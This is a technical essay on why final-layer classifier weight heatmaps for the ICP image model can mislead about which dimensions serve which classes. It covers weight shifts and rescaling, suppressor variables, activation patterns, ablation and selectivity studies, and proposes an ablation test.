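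The evidence on image classifiers, which are closer to ICP, is more divided. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with principal components, which are rotated axes ordered by how much the activity varies along them. The principal components gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand. Cammarata reports the opposite for a modified version of InceptionV1, a later design. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were interpretable, but 99 to 100% were after architectural changes meant to help deep layers learn. The model size and training data stayed the same.

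If so, how legible single dimensions are can depend heavily on architecture, which complicates the comparison between ICP and ICP-ALL. Both heatmaps come from VGG, a design from the same period as InceptionV1, so the "fused" weights of the ordinary network might reflect its architecture more than a lack of information constraints. There is also reason to expect less alignment in ICP than in these language models. Tigges and colleagues define a neuron as a unit that has passed through a nonlinear function. Such functions act on each unit separately, so the next layer generally cannot undo a rotation that comes before them. ICP draws z and y from Gaussian distributions and feeds them to a linear classifier, which can undo a rotation.

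To test whether ICP's axes separate the classes better than random axes, one could apply many random rotations to z, and separately to y, counter-rotating the classifier's weights and recalculating the class-separation score each time. This would require no retraining and change no predictions. If the trained axes scored no higher than the rotated ones, any class separation in the heatmap would be no greater than expected by chance. If they scored higher, the same test on ICP-ALL would show whether the information terms contributed to the alignment or whether it arose without them.

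## Why classifier weights do not identify features

Even if ICP's dimensions passed the rotation test by lining up with the classes better than random axes do, the classifier's weights could still mislead a reader about what each dimension represents. Different weights can produce the same predictions, and the best possible weights can favour a dimension that carries no information about the class. Both problems arise even when the representation is fixed, so they affect any heatmap of a final layer.

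### Adding the same vector to every row

The softmax function depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same vector v to every row of W changes every logit by the same amount, v₁r₁ + v₂r₂ + … + v_d r_d. This multiplies every exponential in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels when each exponential is divided by their sum. The probabilities therefore stay the same for every image.

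Here is a case with two classes, where the new weights come from subtracting 1 from every old one:

| | Original weights | Shifted weights |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 0) | (1, −1) |
| dog | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) |
| Probability of cat when r = (1, 0) | 88% | 88% |
| Class-separation score | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of squared weights | 8 | 4 |

The original heatmap has perfect class separation, and the shifted one is a single colour.

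Weight decay removes this freedom in trained networks by selecting one version of the weights, but here that version gives the flat heatmap. The sum of squared weights is lowest when the weights in each column average zero, so weight decay pushes every column towards that average. With only two classes the heatmap is always flat, since two weights that average zero have the same absolute value.

With ten classes the problem is milder. A column with a weight of 1 for cat and 0 for the other nine classes has an average of 0.1, so weight decay shifts the weights to 0.9 for cat and −0.1 for the rest. Cat still stands out clearly, but the class-separation score falls from 1 to 0.22. A dimension with equal weights for six classes and zero weights for the other four would have had exactly the same score before the shift.

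Dimensions that serve several classes are easier to misread. Suppose a dimension has a weight of 1 for CIFAR-10's six animals and 0 for its four vehicles. The shift subtracts 0.6 from every weight, leaving 0.4 for animals and −0.6 for vehicles. The probabilities stay the same, because raising six logits has the same effect on them as lowering the other four. But a heatmap of absolute values is now darker for the vehicles, so a dark cell doesn't show that a dimension supports a class.

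In plain gradient descent on cross-entropy without weight decay, the updates to each column of classifier weights sum to zero, so the column's average stays at its random starting value. Anyone comparing two weight heatmaps should therefore first subtract each column's average and keep the signs.

### Changing the scale of a dimension

A dimension's scale is just as arbitrary. Doubling its values and halving its weights leaves every logit unchanged but makes its heatmap column paler. The same happens with brain recordings. *Distractor anticipation during working memory is associated with theta and beta oscillations* notes that electrodes with large voltage changes can get small weights, and those with small changes can get large ones.

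Scale matters particularly for ICP because training treats the two parts of the representation differently. Consider a dimension of z whose mean varies between images with variance m², around an overall average of zero, and whose noise has variance σ². Its average KL penalty, in nats, is

½(m² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

Rescaling the dimension doesn't change the ratio of m² to σ², so the dimension carries the same information. For any ratio, the penalty is lowest when m² + σ² = 1, so training pulls the dimension's total variance towards 1. The enriched part, y, has no such penalty, and its discriminator can adapt to any scale, so the size of y's values depends on incidental things such as weight decay and normalisation layers.

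Suppose the classifier relies equally on twelve dimensions to recognise cats, two from z and ten from y. The z dimensions each have a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 1, while the y dimensions each have a standard deviation of 5 and a weight of 0.2. A change of one standard deviation in any of the twelve therefore moves the cat logit by 1. But the heatmap of the weights shows two dark cells on the left for z and ten much paler cells on the right for y. Multiplying each weight by its dimension's standard deviation would make all twelve cells the same colour.

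Comparisons within z are safer, because all its dimensions are pulled equally towards unit variance. This helps Hu and colleagues' claim that only a few dimensions of z matter. It doesn't help comparisons between z and y, or between the ICP and ICP-ALL panels, since ICP-ALL has no KL penalty on either z or y.

### Choosing the weights before training

Shifts and changes of scale leave some recoverable structure in the weights. An experiment in *Fix your classifier* (Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry, 2018) raises a more basic doubt about whether that structure is needed at all. The experiment kept the last layer's weights at values chosen before training, so the earlier layers had to learn a representation that suited those weights.

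Their fixed matrices have rows of equal length at right angles to one another. One can generate such a matrix at random or use a Hadamard matrix, in which every entry is +1 or −1. Hoffer and colleagues also scaled every representation to length 1. The last layer then had only two things left to learn: a constant for each class and one scale factor for all the logits. These were the accuracies on images held out from training:

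| Network | Dataset | Learned weights | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet56 | CIFAR-10 | 93.03% | 93.14% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 77.73% | 77.67% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| DenseNet169 | ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.0% |
| ShuffleNet | ImageNet | 65.9% | 65.4% |

The largest drop in accuracy was half a percentage point, in a network whose last layer held 53% of all parameters. On CIFAR-10, the network with fixed weights made considerably more errors on its training images but was equally accurate on new images.

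A heatmap of a Hadamard matrix is a single colour, with a class-separation score of 0. Here is one for four classes:

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 | Dimension 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| dog | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| ship | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| truck | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Dimension 1 adds the same amount to every logit, so it has no effect. Dimension 3 must separate animals from vehicles, while dimension 2 must group cats with ships. Swapping the rows for dog and ship before training makes dimensions 2 and 3 exchange these roles. The signs of the weights determine which classes a dimension must tell apart, but not which visual features the network will use to do so. Two networks trained on unrelated sets of images could have identical last layers.

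An identity matrix, which has a 1 for each class in its own column and 0 everywhere else, also has rows of equal length at right angles to each other. Its heatmap would show perfect class separation before training. A researcher could therefore get a score of 0 or 1 just by choosing the matrix, and rotating the representation converts one case into the other.

Learned weights could still be meaningful despite this experiment, because ordinary training adapts the weights and the representation to each other. Hoffer and colleagues also found an exception in language modelling, where the classes are about 33,000 words and random orthogonal weights gave poor results. Weights taken from existing word vectors, which place related words close together, did much better, with a perplexity of 81.2, though learned weights did better still at 74.1 (lower is better). Hoffer and colleagues suspect that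 the rows of the weight matrix need to reflect similarities between words. Learned weights may therefore reflect real relationships between classes, even if they don't identify features.

The experiment also does not show what the dimensions represented. *Regular Polytope Networks* (2021), a later paper on fixed classifiers, points out that Hoffer and colleagues did not investigate the internal representation. The heatmap would have looked the same whether a person could name many of the dimensions or none.

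### A dimension that only cancels noise

The misleading heatmaps so far have come from interchangeable weights, but weights can mislead even when they are the only correct ones, up to an overall scale. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain why in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, a paper on classifiers that infer a person's mental state from brain recordings.

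Their simplest example carries over directly to images. Let s be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let d be something unrelated to the class, such as the brightness of the photograph. The representation has two dimensions:

r₁ = s + d

r₂ = d

Subtracting r₂ from r₁ leaves s, so a classifier with weights (1, −1) classifies every image correctly. The two weights are equally large, although r₂ alone contains no information about whether the image shows a cat or a dog. If d has a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 2, the best classifier using r₁ alone is right 69% of the time, and one using r₂ alone is right 50% of the time.

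Statisticians call a dimension like r₂ a suppressor, and it can get the largest weight in absolute value. If brightness affected the first dimension twice as strongly, so that r₁ = s + 2d, the correct weights would be (1, −2), and the darker column would be the one for r₂, which has no class information.

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) conclude from a similar example in *Learning how to explain neural networks* that the distractor, here d, largely determines the direction of a linear model's weights. The weights have to cancel the distractor, so they must change whenever the proportions in which it affects the dimensions change.

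Not every suppressor gets a large weight. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out the general case for two dimensions with Gaussian noise in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. If only the first dimension depends on the class, the best weights satisfy

w₂ / w₁ = −c σ₁ / σ₂

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the noise and c is its correlation between the two dimensions. With equal noise and a correlation of 0.1, the suppressor's weight is only a tenth of the other. With a correlation of 0.8 and twice as much noise in the first dimension, it is 1.6 times as large.

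Earlier layers of a deep network could do the subtraction and pass on s alone, which might leave few suppressors in the last layer. In ICP, the KL penalty favours this for z, because storing both r₁ and r₂ also stores the brightness, which takes extra bits. The enrichment term has the opposite effect on y, since it rewards details of the image whether or not they help classification. Suppressors therefore seem more likely in y, where Hu and colleagues interpret the many weights as a sign that many dimensions are necessary.

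Some evidence suggests that ordinary image classifiers cancel noise internally. For every neuron in VGG16, Kindermans and colleagues compared two directions in the neuron's input, that of its weights and one learned from data to capture the signal the neuron extracts. The learned direction captured more information, which they take as a sign that the weights largely serve to cancel distractors. Hu and colleagues' heatmaps also come from a VGG network, but nobody has made this comparison for ICP's final layer.

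### From weights to activation patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues propose a correction that uses the data as well as the weights. The weights describe how to calculate the score from the dimensions. The correction instead describes how each dimension varies with the score.

Let q be the classifier's score for cat over dog, so q = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂. Assume that every variable has an average of zero, and write the representation as

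r = a q + ε

where a is the activation pattern and ε is whatever part of the representation is uncorrelated with the score. Multiplying both sides by q and averaging over images removes ε:

Cov(r, q) = a Var(q)

Since q is a weighted sum of the dimensions, its covariance with them is Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the dimensions. The pattern is therefore

a = Σw / Var(q)

In the brightness example, s has variance 1 and d has variance 4. The variance of r₁ is 5, the variance of r₂ is 4 and the covariance between them is 4. The score equals s, so its variance is 1, and the pattern is

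a₁ = 5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1

a₂ = 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0

The pattern gives the suppressor zero, which correctly shows that it does not vary with the class.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues tested the correction on 100 simulated datasets with 64 measurement channels, in which they knew how strongly the signal appeared in each channel. The weights of an ordinary logistic regression had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern. A penalty on squared weights, as in weight decay, raised the correlation to 0.76, and a penalty that favours sparse weights raised it to 0.65. In all three cases, the classifier put large weights on a group of channels that contained only the distractor. Activation patterns calculated from the same classifiers had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern.

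The result for sparse weights is relevant to ICP because it shows that suppressors can be present even when few weights are large. The distractor channels also repeatedly received large weights across the simulated datasets, so finding the same dark columns after retraining ICP with new random seeds would not rule out suppressors either.

Weights and patterns are proportional when the dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variances. The KL penalty on z encourages this because, for a given amount of information, the penalty is lowest when z as a whole follows a standard Gaussian distribution. If training gets close to that, the weights on z should resemble their patterns. The objective does not encourage the dimensions of y to be uncorrelated or have equal variances.

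Nobody can interpret a weight matrix with confidence without knowing these correlations. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, point out that the same weights can serve different purposes on different data. If r₁ = s − d and r₂ = d, where s is the class signal and d is a distractor, the weights (1, 1) cancel the distractor. If r₁ and r₂ are two equally noisy measurements of s with independent errors, the same weights average them. A heatmap of the weights would be identical in both cases, but only r₁ carries class information in the first, while both dimensions do in the second.

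With ten classes, the correction should use differences between logits, or each logit minus the average of all ten, because adding the same vector to every row of W changes each dimension's covariance with the raw logits. Patterns also depend on units, because doubling a dimension doubles its entry in the pattern and halves its weight. Dividing by standard deviations turns covariances into correlations and removes this dependence. In the simulation, however, the correlation between a channel and the class dropped sharply where the distractor was also strong, even though the signal there was as strong as elsewhere.

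### What a pattern leaves out

An activation pattern describes association, and a classifier can ignore a dimension that is strongly associated with its output. Suppose the representation has a third dimension, r₃ = s, to which the classifier gives a weight of zero. The last column of this table gives the accuracy if one sets the dimension to zero and leaves the other weights as they are:

| Dimension | Weight | Activation pattern | Accuracy without it |
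|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ = s + d | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| r₂ = d | −1 | 0 | 69% |
| r₃ = s | 0 | 1 | 100% |

The pattern gives r₃ the same value as r₁, although this classifier would make the same predictions without r₃. It gives r₂ a value of zero, although accuracy would fall from 100% to 69% without r₂. Wilming and colleagues prove that in their general case, too, the pattern gives the suppressor zero, even though removing or shuffling its values increases the classifier's error whenever the noise is correlated.

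ICP probably has many dimensions like r₃. In the network that Panousis and colleagues examined, ICP's two parts shared at least 1.97 bits about the label, so either part could contain class information that the combined classifier barely uses. These dimensions would appear dark in a heatmap of activation patterns. The heatmap could show where class information is, but could not confirm Hu and colleagues' claim about which dimensions classification depends on.

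Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues illustrate the difference between patterns and weights with two users of brain recordings. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know which regions are involved in a function, and should look at the patterns. An engineer building a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate needs the most accurate estimate of the patient's mental state, and should use the weights. Someone interpreting an image classifier may want to know both where the information is and how the classifier combines it.

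Patterns also miss relationships that are not linear. Suppose a dimension r is −1 for dogs, 0 for ships and 1 for cats, so it identifies ships perfectly, and the three classes are equally common. A classifier could use the logits −4r for dog, 2 for ship and 4r for cat, which always give the right answer. Ship's weight is zero, and its activation pattern is also zero because its logit is constant, so both heatmaps would have an empty cell for ship. *cc-Shapley* (2026) notes more generally that measures that consider one variable at a time avoid irrelevant variables but miss information that only exists in combinations of variables.

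It is unclear whether a classifier "uses" a suppressor. Changing r₂ alone changes the score, but a real change in brightness affects both r₁ and r₂ and leaves the score unchanged. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that such cases make the everyday notion of basing a decision on a feature ambiguous. For instance, if a hiring model puts weight on a protected attribute, one can't tell from the weight alone whether it does so because the attribute predicts the outcome or in order to remove the attribute's influence from another variable.

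Using a suppressor is not necessarily a fault either. *Feature salience* (2026) reports on image models trained on pictures with watermarks unrelated to the class. The models performed equally well on images without watermarks, so correcting them would have been unnecessary and might have reduced their accuracy.

### Patterns and filters inside networks

The original correction applies to linear models, so it covers ICP's last layer but not the layers that turn an image into z and y. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends it to non-linear models. Its method, PatternLocal, approximates the model near one input with a linear model, then calculates an activation pattern from similar training examples.

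They demonstrate the problem with three inputs, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The label depends only on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, so the ideal model computes

(x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) = s₁s₂

At an input with s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −1, the slopes of this function with respect to the three inputs are −1, 2 and 3. The largest is for x₃, which contains only the distractor. If s₁ and s₂ each have variance 1, multiplying the slopes by the covariance matrix of the inputs gives −1, 2 and 0.

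On 2,500 simulated examples, three common explanation methods that rely on local slopes or linear approximations assigned substantial importance to x₃, while PatternLocal assigned it almost none. PatternLocal also consistently outperformed other methods on artificial images whose informative pixels were known. It requires enough training examples near the input and a simplified description of the image, such as a division into patches. Because it calculates the pattern from the model's own output rather than the true label, it describes the model and not just the task. But it still measures association, so it can assign almost no importance to x₃ even though the ideal model would fail without x₃.

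The distinction has since become important for changing networks as well as explaining them. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) of Goodfire use "filter" for the direction that best detects a concept in a network's activity, and "pattern" for the direction in which the activity moves when the concept changes. When inputs with and without the concept are equally common, the pattern is the difference between the two groups' average representations. The filter is that difference multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix, so the filter and pattern point the same way only in special cases, such as when the activity varies equally in all directions.

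The brightness example shows what can go wrong if one confuses the filter with the pattern. The filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). Removing everything along the filter's direction leaves s/2 + d in both dimensions, and a new classifier could still use this to tell cats from dogs 60% of the time. Removing everything along the pattern's direction leaves only d, and no classifier could use this to do better than chance.

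Fel and colleagues compared the two directions on Waterbirds, a set of images of land birds and water birds placed on land or water backgrounds. In their training images, every bird appeared on the matching background, so the background predicted the label as reliably as the bird did. They kept the image network fixed and trained classifiers on its representation, penalizing them for responding to a chosen background direction. They then measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background.

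This accuracy was about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a non-linear one when the filter was used as the background direction. It was above 94% for both in their main experiments, which used the difference between averages on the same fixed network. Their explanation is that the activity barely varies along the filter's direction, so when that direction is penalised, the classifier can still detect the background from directions with much more variation.

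They also tried directions between and beyond the filter and the pattern, by varying the weight given to a direction's variance relative to its ability to predict the background. Accuracy rose quickly between the filter and the pattern and levelled off around the pattern. It fell again once variance dominated, because the penalty then restricted variation unrelated to the background. A direction slightly beyond the pattern was about 1.5 percentage points better for the non-linear classifier, so the difference between averages is a good choice but not the only correct one.

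## Testing the claim by removing dimensions

Hu and colleagues interpret the heatmap as showing that a few dimensions are enough for classification on one side, while many are necessary on the other. The direct way to check this is ablation, which means removing dimensions and measuring how the predictions change. They based their conclusion on the weights and reported no ablations.

### How an ablation works

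A researcher replaces the values of chosen dimensions with a constant, usually zero or each dimension's mean, on every test image. The researcher leaves the classifier's weights unchanged and compares the new predictions with the old ones. Testing a claim about classes requires measuring the change separately for images of the target class and for all other images.

Two small networks for the four classes cat, dog, ship and truck show what to expect. One has a detector for each class, which is 1 for its own class and 0 otherwise, and has a weight of 1 for that class only. The other is the classifier from the first section whose two dimensions both matter for every class. The margin in this table is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class, and the classifier guesses when classes tie:

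| Ablation | Accuracy on cats | Accuracy on the rest | Margin on cats | Margin on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat detector set to 0 | 25% | 100% | 1 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| cat detector set to its mean, 0.25 | 100% | 100% | 1 → 0.25 | 1 → 0.75 |
| one shared dimension set to 0, which is also its mean | 50% | 50% | 2 → 0 | 2 → 0 |

Removing a shared dimension damages all classes equally, while removing a detector mainly damages its own class. Accuracy doesn't show this damage when the detector is set to its mean. With the cat detector fixed at its mean of 0.25, cat still scores highest on cat inputs because the other three detectors output zero. The margin does show the damage, falling three times as far on cats as on the other classes.

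*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the margin, the correct class's logit and probability, and the share of predictions that change. The logit is the least useful of these for measuring class separation because it also includes contributions that are the same for every class.

The choice of constant can matter too. If a dimension equals 4 on every image, it carries no information and setting it to its mean changes nothing, but setting it to zero shifts the logits and may change many predictions. However, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that the mean did more damage than zero in networks trained on CIFAR-10. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) could not reproduce this in general, and found that the result depended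 on the activation function, the regularisation and the order of removal. The KL penalty pulls the means of z towards zero, so the choice should matter little for z, but it could matter for y.

### What a classifier uses and what it could use

Removing dimensions while keeping the weights fixed shows what the trained classifier uses, whereas fitting a new classifier to the remaining dimensions shows what information they still contain. In the previous section's example, removing r₁ = s + d reduced accuracy to 50%. A refitted classifier would classify every image correctly, because r₃ = s, which the original classifier did not use, also identifies the class.

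Panousis and colleagues trained separate classifiers on z and y. These classifiers were refitted in this sense, so their accuracy does not show how much ICP's combined classifier relies on either part.

Retraining the rest of a network can largely restore its accuracy even after severe damage. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that after about 80% of the filters in a network's most important layers were removed, retraining brought accuracy back to within 4 percentage points of its original value. The trained network needed those filters, but retraining mostly compensated for their loss. A claim that a classifier "requires" many dimensions should therefore specify whether the classifier may be retrained after they are removed.

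### Class selectivity and importance

Most of the relevant experiments start from how dimensions respond to classes rather than from classifier weights. Morcos and colleagues measured class selectivity with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is a unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activity for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The index runs from 0 to 1 if activity cannot be negative. ICP's dimensions can be negative, so it would need a different index. For example, averages of 1 and −0.5 would give a selectivity of 3.

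Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time from three kinds of network and recorded how much the test loss rose. If selective units were especially important, selectivity would be strongly correlated with the rise in loss. The rank correlation was only 0.095 in a small network trained on MNIST. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to raise the loss less. Early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. Selective units also did not appear to matter more in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet.

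The results were similar when they replaced selectivity with each unit's mutual information with the class. They also found that batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activity during training, made units less selective but increased their mutual information with the class. Dimensions can therefore become more informative about the class while becoming less selective, which weakens the inference that an information objective produces dimensions that each serve a single class.

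### Damage to single classes

Accuracy averaged over all classes can hide the effect that class separation predicts. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the removals and measured accuracy for each class separately. One of their networks was an AlexNet that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered the network's overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered its accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms.

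The overall change is small mostly because it is averaged over 365 equally common classes, so losing 23 points on one class lowers the average by 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowers accuracy on some class by over 10 points.

Zhou and colleagues also removed several units in turn, each time choosing the one that most reduced accuracy on a given class. On average, removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while random removals had a negligible effect. Because this procedure selects units by how much their removal reduces accuracy, it shows that a few units can matter greatly to a class, but it doesn't show that anyone could have identified them from their weights or activity.

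For a fairer comparison, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions, obtained by rotating the representation, and again recorded the class that each removal harmed most. Removing actual units did more damage to single classes, so the units were more specialised than random directions. This is encouraging for the study of single dimensions in ordinary classifiers, but it is not evidence about ICP's dimensions.

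Selectivity predicted this kind of damage much better. Removing more selective units tended to cause less overall damage but more damage to the worst-affected class. To see whether selectivity could also identify that class, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple predictor on the units of three networks and tested it on two others. It was right for 38% of units, far above chance with 365 classes.

The bed unit also shows that a specialised unit need not separate classes. It is easy to name, but several classes depend on it because beds appear in several kinds of room.

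These results give some support to weight magnitude as a signal of importance. The sum of a unit's absolute weights predicted how much damage removing it caused, both overall and to single classes. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) likewise describes such sums as one of the best signals of importance. But these sums use the incoming weights of filters inside the network, whereas the ICP heatmap shows a dimension's outgoing weights to each class.

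### How pooling layers reverses the result

Amjad, Liu and Geiger found a different problem with comparing units across a whole network. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST (images of clothing in the same format) and CIFAR-10. The networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Those for CIFAR-10 had four, with 250, 500, 250 and 500 neurons. They varied the activation function and the regularisation, and averaged the results for each setting over 50 random starts for MNIST and FashionMNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10.

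They reduced each neuron's output to on or off and calculated its entropy, its mutual information with the class and its Kullback–Leibler selectivity. The selectivity is the largest KL divergence, across all classes, between how often the neuron is on for a class and how often it is on overall.

These are the values, in bits, for three invented neurons and ten equally common classes:

| Neuron is on for | Entropy | Mutual information | KL selectivity |
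|---|---|---|---|
| every cat and nothing else | 0.47 | 0.47 | 3.32 |
| every image in five of the classes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a random half of the images in every class | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Mutual information is higher for the five-class neuron than for the cat detector, while KL selectivity is far higher for the cat detector. An objective that rewards mutual information for each neuron would therefore not favour single-class detectors.

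Amjad and colleagues removed neurons cumulatively, from the top or bottom of a ranking, because other neurons often compensate for the loss of one. When they ranked all neurons in an MNIST network together, removing those with the least mutual information did more damage than removing neurons at random. The effect was mild in networks trained with weight decay and severe in those trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Morcos and colleagues also found that informative units are not the most important ones.

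Within single layers, the relationship was generally the opposite. In networks with ReLU activations, removing neurons with high mutual information or KL selectivity usually did the most damage. Four invented neurons show how both results can be true:

| Layer | Neuron | Mutual information | Accuracy lost on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | A | 0.1 bits | 6 points |
| first | B | 0.2 bits | 8 points |
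| second | C | 0.5 bits | 1 point |
| second | D | 0.6 bits | 2 points |

Within each layer, the more informative neuron is more important. Across all four neurons, however, the correlation between informativeness and importance is −0.87, because second-layer neurons are more informative but less important. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. In the real networks, first-layer neurons detected general features that later neurons combined, so each carried little information about the class on its own, but the later layers depended on them. Second-layer neurons carried more information about the class but often duplicated one another.

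The positive relationship within layers was weak or unclear with sigmoid activations and with batch normalisation. In the second layer of the FashionMNIST network, removing the least selective neurons was worse than removing neurons at random. Amjad and colleagues note that a selectivity ranking can fail if every top-ranked neuron recognises the same easy class, because none of them then tells the other classes apart.

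Their CIFAR-10 network also shows why sufficiency and necessity need separate tests. In its fourth hidden layer, 100 of the top-ranked neurons were enough for full accuracy, but the network kept some ability to classify until the researchers removed about 250. Counting large weights could not have given both numbers.

The ICP heatmap covers only one layer, but that layer's two parts, z and y, could produce the same reversal. If z has a few indispensable dimensions and y has many that duplicate one another, ranking them all together could make dimensions with large weights look unimportant, even if weight size is a good guide to importance within each part. Any test should therefore rank the dimensions of z and y separately.

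### Training for more or less selectivity

Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a selective unit, not whether it needed to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding average selectivity to the training loss:

loss = cross-entropy − α × average selectivity

A positive α encourages selectivity and a negative one discourages it. They applied the term to the convolutional layers, but not to the output layer, and trained 20 networks for each setting. These were the effects of discouraging selectivity:

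| Network | Dataset | Selectivity divided by | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 3 | none detectable |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 2.5 | none |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | about −2 points |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 5 | −0.5 points |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 10 | about −1 point |

Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy in all three networks. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, even the weakest setting lowered accuracy significantly, and at α = 5 it fell from 52% to about 25%.

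A network could satisfy the penalty by moving its selectivity from individual units to combinations of units, so Leavitt and Morcos also searched for the combination with the highest selectivity. That maximum fell as the penalty grew, which suggests that most of the selectivity was gone. But it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, so class information near the output may have remained in directions that no single unit represents. This is most likely to happen in a representation that feeds directly into the classifier, as ICP's does.

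These results make accuracy an even weaker argument for class separation in ICP. Its lower error rate does not show that its dimensions became more selective, since networks can improve by becoming less selective. But the results do not show that selectivity is useless to a person reading the network. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests that studying selectivity in single neurons may be a misleading way to understand how networks function. That conclusion is too strong for a network designed to be read, where some loss of accuracy might be acceptable if each dimension serves one class.

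### Later studies

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) confirms that removing class-selective units from a trained ResNet-50 hurts accuracy less than removing random ones. The experiments removed units from one group of layers at a time, so differences in depth are unlikely to explain all of the effect. But ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation, and Amjad and colleagues found no clear relationship in networks trained with it.

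In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) identified class-specific neurons in an audio model. Switching off 22 neurons shared by angry and happy speech lowered accuracy on both emotions and had only minor effects on the others. Switching off 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz improved accuracy on country and pop. Random sets of the same size had little or no effect in either case. So class-specific neurons can affect classification without mainly supporting the classes that activate them.

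Other studies have used more careful controls. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) tests 2,672 neurons in the language model Pythia-160M that have close counterparts in another model. Removing them harmed predictions much more than removing the same number of other neurons with the same distribution over layers. The comparison used five random samples of other neurons. Selectivity was a worse guide to importance in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026), which studies noisy images and restores neurons instead of removing them. Restoring only the 36 neurons that responded selectively to the noise did not improve reconstruction.

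Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test of weight magnitude in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* They use "neuron" to mean a single weight, which corresponds to one cell of a heatmap rather than a whole column. They ranked the weights of image classifiers twice, once by absolute value and once by how much accuracy fell when they set each weight to zero. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by about 25% at most, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

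The low overlap is partly due to noise, because removing one weight from a large network barely changes its accuracy. The ranking also mixed weights from all layers, which can cause the same problem as mixing neurons. When Chen and colleagues removed the largest tenth of weights together, ResNet accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to chance and did not recover with retraining, although it did recover when they removed any other tenth instead. They traced the lasting damage to a narrow band around the largest 0.1%. Very large weights can therefore be essential, even though size is a poor guide to the importance of most other weights.

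### A test for the ICP heatmap

The same methods can test whether the dark cells in ICP's heatmap mark dimensions that serve particular classes. The test ranks weights only within a class, so it does not matter how Hu and colleagues normalised the rows. It would go as follows:

1. Train ICP and each control network with at least ten random seeds, and store z and y for all test images. To reduce the effect of random draws, use the mean of each Gaussian.
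2. For each class, rank the dimensions of z by absolute weight, and do the same for y. Repeat with corrected weights, after subtracting each column's average and multiplying by the dimension's standard deviation.
3. Set the k highest-ranked dimensions to their means, for values of k chosen in advance, such as 1, 2, 5 and 10. Record the change in accuracy and margin for the target class and for the other nine.
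4. Repeat with many random sets of k dimensions from the same part, and with the k dimensions that contribute most to the target class.
5. Fit a new linear classifier to the remaining dimensions to see how much of the loss it can recover.

For the contribution ranking, one can average this quantity over training images of class c:

(W_cj − average of column j) × (r_j − mean of r_j)

Setting dimension j to its mean lowers the logit of class c, relative to the average logit, by exactly this amount. Removing the k top-ranked dimensions therefore causes the largest average fall that removing any k dimensions could cause on those images. If removing dimensions by weight causes nearly as large a fall, the heatmap picks out the right dimensions. If the fall is much smaller, the heatmap is a poor guide even to what the classifier uses.

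The main result would be the drop in margin on the target class minus the average drop on the other classes. In the four-class example, setting the cat detector to its mean reduces the margin by 0.75 on cats and by 0.25 on the other classes, a difference of 0.5. For the shared dimension, the difference is zero.

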